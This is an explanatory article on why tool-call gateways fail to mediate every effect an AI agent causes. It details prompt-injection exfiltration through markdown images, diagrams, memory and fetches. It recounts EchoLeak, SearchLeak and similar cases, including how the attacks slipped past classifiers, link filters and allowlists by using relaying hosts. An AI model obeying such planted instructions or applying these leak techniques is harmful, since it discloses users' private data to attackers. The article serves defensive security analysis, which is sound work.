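# Effects of AI agents that bypass tool-call checks: rendered output, links, memory, code sandboxes and files

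## Complete mediation and the gateway that checks tool calls

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and a loop that lets it take several steps towards a task. People use agents to sort mail, research purchases, write software and move money. Agents can make mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, so many operators place a tool gateway between the model and its tools. The gateway inspects each action the model requests before it happens, and allows it, refuses it or asks a person.

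The gateway protects the user only from effects that pass through it. An effect here is a change of state or a disclosure of information, outside the agent, that the model's output causes. Sending an email through a tool is an effect. So is a chat window loading an image from a web address the model wrote, but no tool runs in that case, so the gateway has nothing to inspect. This violates complete mediation, the principle that every access or effect must be checked. The principle comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s.

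### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, which has an effect only when the surrounding software recognises part of it as a request. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.

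OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, such as get_weather with the location Paris. The application runs its own code with those arguments, then sends the result back to the model, which returns a final answer or more calls. Each result joins the context, the text the model reads before producing its next output, and the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools.

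Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software always receives the call before it runs and can refuse it, and a gateway sits at this point. However, the developer does not always control this point. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually learns of such a call after it has finished. A gateway inside that application can then record the call but no longer refuse it.

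### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The main reason to distrust a tool call is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read and the model follows them. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one stream of text, with no internal boundary between them, and predicts what comes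 next. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

Filters that look for suspicious phrases do poorly against attacks that read like office correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email is written as a follow-up on restructuring materials and contains an instruction for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares the problem to social engineering, in which attackers manipulate human staff, and concludes that designers should both try to prevent the deception and limit what a deceived agent can do.

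Models vary widely in how susceptible they are to injections. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models on injections that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and 12 cheaper models of the kind companies choose for high-volume work attempted it in 60%. One flagship model never attempted it, while two of the cheaper models attempted it in every trial. These rates count attempts in a closed test environment, so they measure how often a gateway would have had a forbidden action to block.

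Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which the user had no right to touch. The compiler overwrote it because the file was in the directory where the compiler had permission to write. According to Hardy, the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's request, and could not state which one it was using for a given write.

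An agent with access to a mailbox is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It can read and send mail with the user's authority, and it takes in text from anyone who writes to that address. If the surrounding software runs every well-formed call, Mellafe Zuvic writes, "it has delegated the authorization decision to an untrusted parser". Hardy's fix was to give the compiler a separate, explicit permission for each file. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", with no equivalent fix inside the model, and recommends deterministic safeguards outside it. These are ordinary code that constrains the agent's actions whatever the model outputs.

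### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They call complete mediation, the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", the primary underpinning of the protection system. The checks must hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal use. Designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse an earlier verdict, since permissions may have changed. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This last requirement is hard to meet for agents, because a model's request to send an email has the same form whether the user's words or a stranger's prompted it.

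Saltzer and Schroeder also describe protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. A tool gateway is the guard, but whether there is a wall depends on everything else that handles the model's output.

Three years earlier a panel advising the US Air Force had worked out what the guard itself should be like. Its problem was a computer shared by people with different security clearances, one of whom might be hostile and able to run programs of his own. Barriers around the building do not help against someone who already has legitimate access, and an agent that has read a malicious email presents a similar difficulty. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every reference by a program to other programs, data or devices with a list of what that user may do. The component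 that implements it has to meet three requirements:

- It "must be tamper proof", since anyone who can alter the check can defeat it.
- It "must always be invoked". If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and the testers must be able to assure themselves that those tests are complete. Otherwise nobody can know that the other requirements hold.

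Anderson then applied the list to a working system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, and this check worked correctly whenever it ran. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

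### One email through the gateway

A fictional office assistant, built from common components, works for Ines in the finance department of a mid-sized company. It reads her mail, fetches web pages, keeps a memory of her projects between sessions, runs code in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files and network) and answers her in a chat pane. A gateway checks its tool calls. It allows reading and searching without interruption but requires her approval before any email is sent.

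She tells the assistant to confirm Thursday's meeting with the auditors. The model emits a call to a tool named send_email, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The gateway parses the call and checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. This check can reject a malformed address, but it can't detect that a well-formed one belongs to an attacker. Many agents check nothing more. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools the model can use, but by default none refuses a call because of the particular values in it. In a demonstration with a mock merchant account, LangChain's standard code redirected payouts to an attacker's account as soon as the model emitted the call.

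After parsing a call, the gateway checks it against rules the operator wrote in advance. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial version that keeps the rules outside the agent's code and evaluates every request passing through the company's gateway. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is under $500. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's gateway, applies a fixed sequence of tests. It refuses any tool the policy does not list, any restricted argument outside its allowlist (a list of permitted values), any payment above a ceiling and any call that lacks a required safeguard against repetition. It also treats errors as refusals. The policy must come from somewhere the model cannot write to, because text that corrupts the call could otherwise corrupt the rules too.

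A small mistake in this code can let through a call that should be refused. An early ScopeGate prototype accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number") because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. After the fix, none of 48 hand-built evasions succeeded, nor did any of 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that was told why each attempt was refused and tried again.

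For email, Ines's policy neither permits nor refuses the call, so the gateway pauses and shows her the recipient, subject and text. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". The current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps the recommendation and lets application developers choose the form of the approval prompt. No gateway can supply the reviewer's judgement. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system with a mathematically verified core for authorising agents' calls. The system requires an approval and prevents the agent from using it twice, but the paper lists the reviewer's correctness among its assumptions.

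Ines approves, and the tool runs. If her assistant had kept her mail password in its sandbox, a script there with network access could have sent messages without calling send_email. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design for changes to cloud infrastructure in which the agent holds no standing credentials. The broker that checks a request also creates a short-lived credential for that one action and carries it out.

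Finally, the gateway logs the call, the verdict and the outcome, and the word "sent" returns to the model's context. Some gateways also check the tool's response, as Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies. The log should include refused calls as well as successful ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and David C points out that failed calls may reveal the early ones.

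### The condition that no other path exists

All of this concerns calls that reach the gateway. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a gateway with all three of Anderson's properties, but its claim to complete mediation depends on a deployment in which "there is no alternative path" to the tools. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) likewise treats complete mediation as a condition the installer must meet, and offers several ways to meet it. These range from the weakest, which relies on discipline to route every tool through one point in the code, to the strongest, which blocks tool processes from reaching any network destination except the gateway.

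Two other projects show what happens when the condition fails. The test suite in *CONTINUITY* (2026) deliberately includes a direct route around the checks, and the forbidden effect occurs through it even though every permit mechanism on the normal route works correctly. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, originally reported 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated. A rebuilt test harness counted 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, and the paper withdrew the original claim, keeping a narrower one for tool calls and the functions that the system offers to agents.

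Even a perfect count of tool calls would omit any effect an agent causes without making one. *Kairos* (2026) argues for a monitor at the operating system boundary instead, because monitors at the tool-call layer "see only the actions an agent declares".

### A blocked attempt

On Friday Ines asks the assistant to summarise the week's mail about the budget and check the figures against a private spreadsheet of planned redundancies. One message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph meant for the assistant. It is phrased as a routine request from the auditors and asks the assistant to send the spreadsheet to an outside address. The model has already opened the spreadsheet to check the figures for Ines. It then outputs a call to send_email with the outside address as the recipient and the spreadsheet's contents in the body.

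The gateway parses the call, finds the rule for email and pauses. Ines sees an address she does not recognise above a list of her colleagues' names and refuses. The tool does not run, the log records the attempt, and the model receives a message that the user declined. On this path the gateway meets Anderson's requirements. It ran when it had to, the stranger's text could not alter it, and its rule is simple enough for anyone to verify.

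Ines's gateway has stopped one email, but the spreadsheet and the stranger's paragraph are still in the model's context, and the loop has not ended. The assistant can still write in the chat pane, fetch a page, save a note to memory, run a script or produce a file, and the gateway either allows these actions without requiring approval or never receives them. Anthropic's guide says a model can describe actions such as sending an email, "but only a tool can perform them". Mellafe Zuvic is more guarded and states that ScopeGate does not constrain ordinary text returned to a user. Ines needs what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, which lets a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

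## Which effects a tool gateway does not see

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses the kind of confinement Ines needs. It lists ways a borrowed program could leak a customer's private data to the program's owner. The program could send the owner a message, write a file for the owner to collect later, encode a few bits in the bill, or vary its workload so that another program could measure the slowdown. Lampson concluded that a trustworthy system must enumerate and block every such channel, but doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

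Ines's gateway guards one channel, the tool call. Listing the others takes a definition that doesn't mention tools.

### Effects and effect channels

As before, an effect is any change or disclosure outside the agent that the model's output causes. An effect channel is a path by which the output causes an effect, regardless of who or what carries it out. *Kairos* offers a workable boundary for what counts as outside the agent, treating temporary files inside the agent's environment as part of the agent and files that outlive the session as outside it.

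When Ines's chat pane loads an image from an address in the assistant's reply, the address is output, her browser's request for the image is the effect, and the path from the reply through the chat pane to the browser is the effect channel.

A side channel reveals information through the way a system runs, such as how long it takes. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov describes timing channels as transmitting information "by when something happens (rather than what)".

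*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task effect more narrowly, as a consequential change outside the agent "caused by a tool call". It divides tools into query tools, which read external state, and effect tools, which change it. Under this definition, the image request is not an effect. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closer to the wide definition. It also guards tool calls and similar endpoints, but its policy must not treat a text field in a call as harmless data if the field can trigger a renderer, a bot or a later agent.

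### Refusing every call

A simple test finds many of the missing channels. If the gateway refused every tool call, what could the model's output still bring about?

In Ines's case, the gateway would miss many effects. The chat pane would still load images. Ines would still read the reply, and might click a link in it or follow its advice. Monitoring software might copy the reply into a log that an administrator opens. The application might also save a summary of the conversation and load it next week. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) calls this a compaction-driven write, in which the system consolidates the history into persistent memory when the context fills up or the session ends, without being asked.

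The test misses channels that start with a permitted call. If the gateway refuses everything, no script runs in the sandbox. Once it permits a call to run code, the script can open network connections that never reach the gateway as separate requests. So the designer also has to check what each permitted call can cause. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes how those messages, when displayed, could leak data through images.

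*DelegateGuard* (2026) reports on effects that pass through a permitted call. The system it describes checks each side effect that a group of cooperating agents proposes. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without these checks and in 9 of 45 with them. The nine leaks that occurred with the checks were all in code review, where the agents were legitimately allowed to post comments that outsiders could see.

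The channels differ in who or what carries out the effect, and this largely determines how much the gateway learns.

| What carries out the effect | What the model's output supplies | What the gateway receives |
|---|---|---|
| The renderer | An image address or other markup in the reply | Nothing |
| Another application | Text or a file that a mail client, log viewer or office program opens | At most, the call that delivered it |
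| The user | A link to click or advice to follow | Nothing |
| A process in the sandbox | Code | The call that starts the code |
| A later session | A note, or conversation that the application summarises | The call that saves the note, if there is one |

### Missing, mistaken and late checks

A leak does not always mean that a check is missing. People often confuse three failures that need different repairs:

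- A channel may have no check. Ines's chat pane loads whatever image address the reply contains.
- A check may ask the wrong question. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a security company's demonstration, the sandbox permitted traffic to Anthropic's own servers without asking whose account would receive the file, and the account was the attacker's.
- A check may come too late. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, the product asked the user whether to trust an outside site after the browser had already sent it the data.

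Another approval prompt would not have helped Notion's users if it also appeared after the request. A check has to finish before what *Stop Means Stop* calls the commit point, after which a tool can no longer revoke an effect on its own.

In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 50 attacks in which a call's argument, such as a recipient, was trusted but the user had not authorised it for the task. A gateway that checked only the argument's provenance (where it came from) let all 50 run. Their own system, IntentFlow, also compares the argument with a statement of what the user intended, and it blocked all 50. A check in the style of CaMeL, an earlier design that restricts where untrusted values may flow, also blocked all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks.

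One product can have several of these failures at once, even for the same effect. *Metis* (2026) points out that tools with different checks can produce equivalent effects, and concludes that a gate must report which effect paths it mediates.

### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on the gateway alone has a short form:

1. The gateway receives only the calls that the model declares.
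2. The model's output also reaches other components, and people, that act on it.
3. An attacker can influence that output.
4. So the gateway's guarantee does not cover every effect that an attacker can bring about.

By construction, the gateway receives only declared calls. A monitor at the boundary of the whole system, such as *Kairos*, is a separate component with different limits.

The product determines whether anything besides the reader acts on the output. If a program displays plain text, loads nothing, keeps no memory and runs no code, only the reader can act on it. In other products, designers tend to underestimate how much of the output other programs act on. Santos-Grueiro counts a field as inert only if the code connecting the gate to the receiving system demonstrates that the system treats it as inert. Patches, database queries and configuration files look like data, but they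 all change what some later program does.

Attackers' influence over the output is the condition that a designer can do most to weaken. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an agent that only picks actions from a fixed menu and never reads the results, so text in those results cannot steer it. A less restrictive pattern lets the model fix its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A poisoned calendar entry then can't add a call, but it can still rewrite the body of an email that the plan already includes. Because controlling which calls run does not control what the output contains, the paper also requires that the outputs of an agent that has read untrusted text be safe for downstream use, and it gives embedded links as an example of the danger.

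Refusing a call doesn't remove the attacker's influence on the model. In one *DelegateGuard* test, the model had one turn to repair its plan after a refusal, and it proposed the same forbidden transmission again.

The gateway would miss some effects even without an attacker. For example, a model that mistakenly puts a salary into an image address still discloses it. An attacker matters because they can cause this mistake deliberately and collect the disclosed data.

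Defenders of gateways can fairly object that researchers promised only to mediate declared tools. Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot bypass the tool boundary, and they leave the confidentiality of message contents to complementary mechanisms. Within those limits, they recorded no successful attack in 949 cases from AgentDojo and 400 from Agent Security Bench, two standard collections of injection tests. Mellafe Zuvic likewise specifies where the guarantee applies, recommending complete mediation "at the tool-call boundary".

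The objection shows that these papers do not overclaim, but their conclusion still holds. It also shows that an operator is likely to assume, wrongly, that private data stayed private because no unauthorised call ran. Ines wants to keep the redundancy list private, and a leak affects her colleagues in the same way whether or not it goes through a declared tool.

### Hard cases for the definition

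A search query is an effect because it sends its words to whoever runs the search service, even though it looks like reading and Liao and colleagues' division would put it among the query tools. When Ines's assistant looks up the auditors' telephone number, the query discloses very little, and a sensible policy permits it. The danger depends on what the query can contain and who receives it. Notion's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a "search" could send private text to a server the attacker chose. Willison suggested removing support for addresses as a short-term fix.

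Read-only web requests cause similar confusion. The web standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, calls a method such as GET "safe" if the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. The server may still make one, and either way it receives the address, which can contain data. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the organization that maintains internet standards, proposes a read-only query method that also sends a body of content with the request. "Read-only" describes what the client asks the server to do with the server's own data, and doesn't limit how much of Ines's data the request sends.

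Writing to an error log is an effect if the log lies outside the agent. A log that disappears with the sandbox is part of the agent's temporary state, but a log on a shared server persists and other people can read it. Lampson would have classed the shared log as a storage channel, which a confined program can write to and an unconfined one can read later. The gateway's own log can be such a channel. When Ines refused Friday's email, the gateway recorded the attempt. If it recorded the full arguments, the IT department can now read her colleagues' names in the log.

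The way a service transmits a reply can leak information through a side channel, even though nothing acts on what the text says. Many services send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) explains that this streaming, together with the model's internal processing, influences the timing and size of the chunks that cross the network. According to *NetEcho* (2025), if each packet carries a single token (a word or part of one), an observer can subtract the fixed overhead to get the token's length, despite the encryption.

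The classification changes if an injected instruction makes the model encode the spreadsheet in the lengths of its replies. The output is then an effect, because it causes the disclosure. Lampson called a channel that nobody intended for transferring information a covert channel. He thought blocking such channels might cost too much, and suggested limiting their capacity as a cheaper alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage.

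### A soundness theorem and its conditions

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) state formally what a monitor of effects can guarantee. Their agents test a client's computer systems for weaknesses, so they need permission to attack some machines and must leave all others alone. In the running example, the agent may contact only the client's subdomains, using GET and HEAD requests. It may make at most 10,000 requests, may not touch local files or start processes, and may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

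A contract C expresses such terms in a form that software can check. Each effect becomes an event e = ⟨σ, p, t, i⟩, where σ is the class of effect, p its parameters, t the time and i the agent responsible. The example has three classes: network traffic, file access and the execution of programs. An event is admissible after a history of earlier events if it meets five conditions:

- Its target is in scope.
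- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- The contract does not also forbid it, since a prohibition overrides a permission.
- It stays within every budget. For each resource r, the cost of e plus the cost of all earlier events must not exceed the limit B(r).
- Every disclosure declared for the event goes to a permitted recipient.

The monitor takes any finite sequence P of proposed events and drops the inadmissible ones, leaving the sequence Run_C(P). The soundness theorem is that Run_C(P) satisfies the contract C for every P. The proof is by induction. An empty history satisfies the contract, a refused event leaves the history unchanged, and an allowed event has passed all five conditions against that history. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so the result holds even if an attacker fully controls the model. David and colleagues checked the formal core in Lean, a proof-checking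 language.

The proof is short because the difficulty lies in what it assumes. Under the Effect Observability Assumption, every real effect of the modelled kinds corresponds to an event, and the monitor mediates that event before it happens. Anyone who applies the theorem to a working product has to meet three obligations that Lean does not check:

- Event-mapping completeness: a correct event represents each real effect.
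- Mediation coverage: each event reaches the monitor before execution, and cannot execute after a refusal.
- Disclosure extraction: the event lists every disclosure that the deployment has chosen to model.

A missing or late check breaks mediation coverage, but a check that tests the wrong property can still meet all three obligations. In this model, a network event contains the destination, port, protocol, method and size, but not the content. Two uploads of equal size to the same server, one to the user's account and one to an attacker's, can therefore produce the same parameters. Unless the designers add the account to the event or to its declared disclosures, and write a rule about it, the theorem still holds when the agent uploads a file to the attacker's account.

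David and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover hidden messages inside permitted content or signals in the timing of events, and that their theorem does not apply if a tool bypasses the monitor. Vetting tools in advance cannot fully close the gap, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever attempt a forbidden effect. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will finish, and that is provably impossible. David and colleagues therefore require operators to confine newly acquired tools in sandboxes where the monitor still checks the tools' effects.

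The monitor's location also affects what it can enforce. A hook in the operating system can block a destination, but it can't read the HTTP method of an encrypted request. Enforcing the example contract therefore requires a proxy, a browser component or another checkpoint that can read the request before encryption. If a page needs images or scripts from other hosts, the contract must name those hosts or the monitor will block them. The contract would stop the image request from Ines's chat pane if her browser's traffic passed through the monitor. But her browser runs on her own laptop, so a monitor that covers only the assistant's servers would record no violation, and the redundancy list would still reach the stranger.

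## Images and markup that the chat interface fetches by itself

The stranger who failed to get the redundancy list by email could still get it through a picture in the assistant's reply.

### How a markdown image sends data

Most chat assistants write their replies in markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark headings, links and images. An image consists of an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and a web address in round brackets, as in `![budget chart](address)`. The model produces this as ordinary text. The renderer, which turns the text into a displayed page, treats it as a picture to load. In Ines's case the leak would take four steps:

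1. The stranger's paragraph leads the model to end its summary with an image. The address points to the stranger's server, and after the server's name the model adds names from the spreadsheet.
2. The chat pane converts the markdown into an HTML image element, which tells a browser to place a picture on the page.
3. Ines's browser reaches the element and requests the picture from that address. She doesn't click anything.
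4. The stranger's server logs the address, as web servers routinely do.

The server receives the names in the request, so it doesn't have to return a picture. If it returns a single transparent pixel, Ines sees only the summary she asked for.

An address can carry private data because most of it is free text. The host name determines which server receives the request, and that server's owner decides what the rest means. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists three places where an attacker can put stolen data: a subdomain (a prefix to the host name), the path and the parameters. The model can also encode the data first, for instance in base64, which turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. Harmless image addresses often contain similar strings, so the renderer can't distinguish the identifier of a stored chart from a colleague's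 encoded salary. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the attacker's server decrypts the request.

### The 2023 disclosures

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, described the technique in spring 2023 in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. The attack used a website that added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it. A visitor who pasted the text into ChatGPT also pasted the instructions, and the reply contained a one-pixel image with chat data in its address (Willison, 2023).

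The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the same fault to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI a day later. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how text on a web page, such as a comment or an advertisement, could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat. In his demonstration, the image appeared only after two more turns of conversation. Its address contained an encoded summary of the page and the chat, including a secret from further down the page.

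On 15 June Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed the fault. He found that his attack no longer worked and that the page now had a content security policy, a rule that limits the addresses from which the browser may load a page's resources. The policy let Bing Chat load images from four Bing hosts, including www.bing.com.

OpenAI first told Rehberger that displaying markdown images was a feature and that it planned no changes, according to *ChatGPT Plugins*. In December 2023 it added a check on each image address, according to Willison's note on *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023). Rehberger reported in the Embrace The Red post of that title that ChatGPT still loaded some images from arbitrary domains.

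### EchoLeak

By 2025 Microsoft protected this channel with several defences in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found a way past all of them and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

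Only employees can use their company's Copilot, but anyone can send them email. When an employee asks a question, Copilot retrieves relevant passages from the company's data, which can include an attacker's email, and places them in the model's context. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by writing one long email with sections on common office subjects, such as leave and onboarding, and repeating the attack's instructions in each. The victim then only had to ask Copilot about one of these subjects. Ravia calls the attack zero-click because it requires only normal use of Copilot.

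The email first got past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections. Aim Labs had written the instructions as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot.

Copilot's replies next went through a filter that removed links to outside sites. The filter recognised the usual form of markdown link, in which the address directly follows the link text. It missed reference-style links, in which a label follows the text and the address for that label appears elsewhere in the reply, but the renderer still turned them into working links. A leak through such a link would have needed a click, so Aim Labs tried a reference-style image instead. The filter missed that too, and the browser tried to fetch the image as soon as it appeared.

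Here the content security policy blocked the request because the attacker's server was not on the list of permitted image hosts. Aim Labs then looked for a permitted host that would forward the request. A SharePoint service would fetch an outside address, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Microsoft Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser therefore requested the image from Teams, and Teams fetched the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

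Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own, so an instruction to mail the data out would have failed. The attack leaked the data through Copilot's reply alone.

The filter and the policy failed for different reasons. The filter parsed the text differently from the renderer, and the attack used a form of link that only the renderer recognised. The policy worked as written, since the browser contacted only permitted hosts, but it had no rule about what those hosts did with the request afterwards. Similarly, the soundness theorem for effect contracts can hold while a file goes to an attacker's account.

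According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs reported the fault in January 2025, Microsoft began partial repairs in April and completed a fix on its servers in May, and both published on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) has two severity scores out of ten. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are based on an attack that is easy, requires no account and no action by the victim, and can expose highly confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and an attacker's limited ability to alter data.

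### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar way to get data out of Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through a company's mail, meetings and files. The attack starts with a link to Microsoft's own website that contains a search query. When the victim clicks the link, Copilot follows the text of the query as an instruction. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and wrote an HTML image element with the email's title in the image address. Email titles can be valuable because some services put security codes in them.

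Microsoft had foreseen that replies might contain dangerous HTML. Its software wrapped the output in code blocks, which make a browser display markup as text instead of acting on it. But it did this only after Copilot had finished the reply. Until then the page showed the raw output as it arrived, so events occurred in this order:

1. The image element arrives in the unfinished reply.
2. The browser displays it and sends the request.
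3. Copilot finishes the reply.
4. The software wraps the output, and the image becomes harmless text.

The wrapping, like Notion's approval prompt, came after the browser had sent the request. Varonis calls this a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. Here the browser sent the request while most of the reply was still to come. Someone who tests only the finished page would see a code block and wrongly conclude that the defence works.

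Varonis recommends sanitizing the output when displaying it. Streamed text requires care because an image element may arrive in several pieces, none of which looks like an image. The renderer can hold back an unfinished element until the rest arrives, or show everything as plain text until the reply is complete. Holding back single elements barely affects the user, because the surrounding words can still appear immediately.

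The request also had to satisfy Copilot's content security policy, which permitted images from any Bing host. Bing's image search lets people submit a picture's address, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing fetched the attacker's address containing the email title. The browser's policy does not apply to requests that Bing's servers make.

The allowlist that Ravia published in 2025 already included every Bing host and the Teams hosts that EchoLeak used. In July 2025, between the EchoLeak and SearchLeak disclosures, Microsoft wrote that after a report it looks "more broadly to protect against the general class of issues, including variants". SearchLeak shows that this takes a lot of work. Someone has to check every service on a permitted host that accepts an address to establish that the host cannot relay data, and must check again whenever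 the host adds such a service.

Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, when it published its entry on 4 June 2026. Varonis published the details on 15 June. Microsoft rates the flaw critical but scores it 6.5 (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). The National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft's assessment is the same as the one behind the database's 7.5 for EchoLeak, except that the victim has to act. The required click lowers the score by one point, although attackers can easily get a victim to click a genuine Microsoft link.

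### Leaks without a markdown image

Both attacks on Copilot used ordinary image markup, but many interfaces also interpret other notations. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight coding agents, which they kept anonymous while reporting the faults to the vendors. They examined the code that handles each notation and looked for anything that would contact an outside server. They found such behavior in how one agent, which they call A2, handles Mermaid, a language for describing diagrams in text. A Mermaid diagram can include an image from a web address, and A2 fetched the image when it drew the diagram, without asking the user.

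In Lee and colleagues' demonstration, the user asked A2 to retrieve issues (bug reports and requests) from a code repository, and one of them contained planted instructions. A2 read a configuration file that held a secret key, then wrote a diagram with the key in a picture's address. The file was outside the project folder, but A2 let the agent read such files without approval. A stricter gateway could have stopped the attack by blocking that read. Once the key was in the model's context, the diagram leaked it without another tool call. The vendor already had a report of the renderer fault when Lee and colleagues reported it.

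Removing markdown images from A2 would not have prevented this leak. The list of things to check has to come from the renderer's code, including any libraries for diagrams, formulas or embedded media, because each library may load outside resources through its own syntax.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a leak in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot, that involved no renderer. A link made Copilot run an attacker's instructions as soon as the page opened. Copilot searched the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail, put what it found into a web address and fetched that address with its own function for summarising web pages. The request came from Copilot's side, so neither a sanitizer in the chat pane nor a browser policy could have blocked it. Closing the tab didn't stop it. A gateway could in principle have detected the fetch, but blocking it would have required a rule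 about which addresses an agent may fetch. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026.

### How the defences compare

Microsoft's 2025 article contrasts deterministic defences with probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. The injection classifier in EchoLeak was probabilistic. The defences below can all be deterministic, but each guarantees something different.

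| Defence | Where it acts | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Removing images | The renderer | Whether an element loads an outside picture |
| Sanitizing before display | The renderer | Which elements and addresses the reply contains |
| Content security policy | The user's browser | The host and path of each request |
| Image proxy | The operator's server | The full address of each picture |

**Removing images** is the simplest fix. Rehberger reported a leak in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, in February 2024. By June the assistant had apparently stopped displaying markdown images, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*. This does little harm to a programming assistant, but a shopping assistant is much less useful without product pictures. Google's markdown sanitizer for Gemini, which the company described in June 2025, blocks only images with external addresses.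 This would have stopped the image step of EchoLeak.

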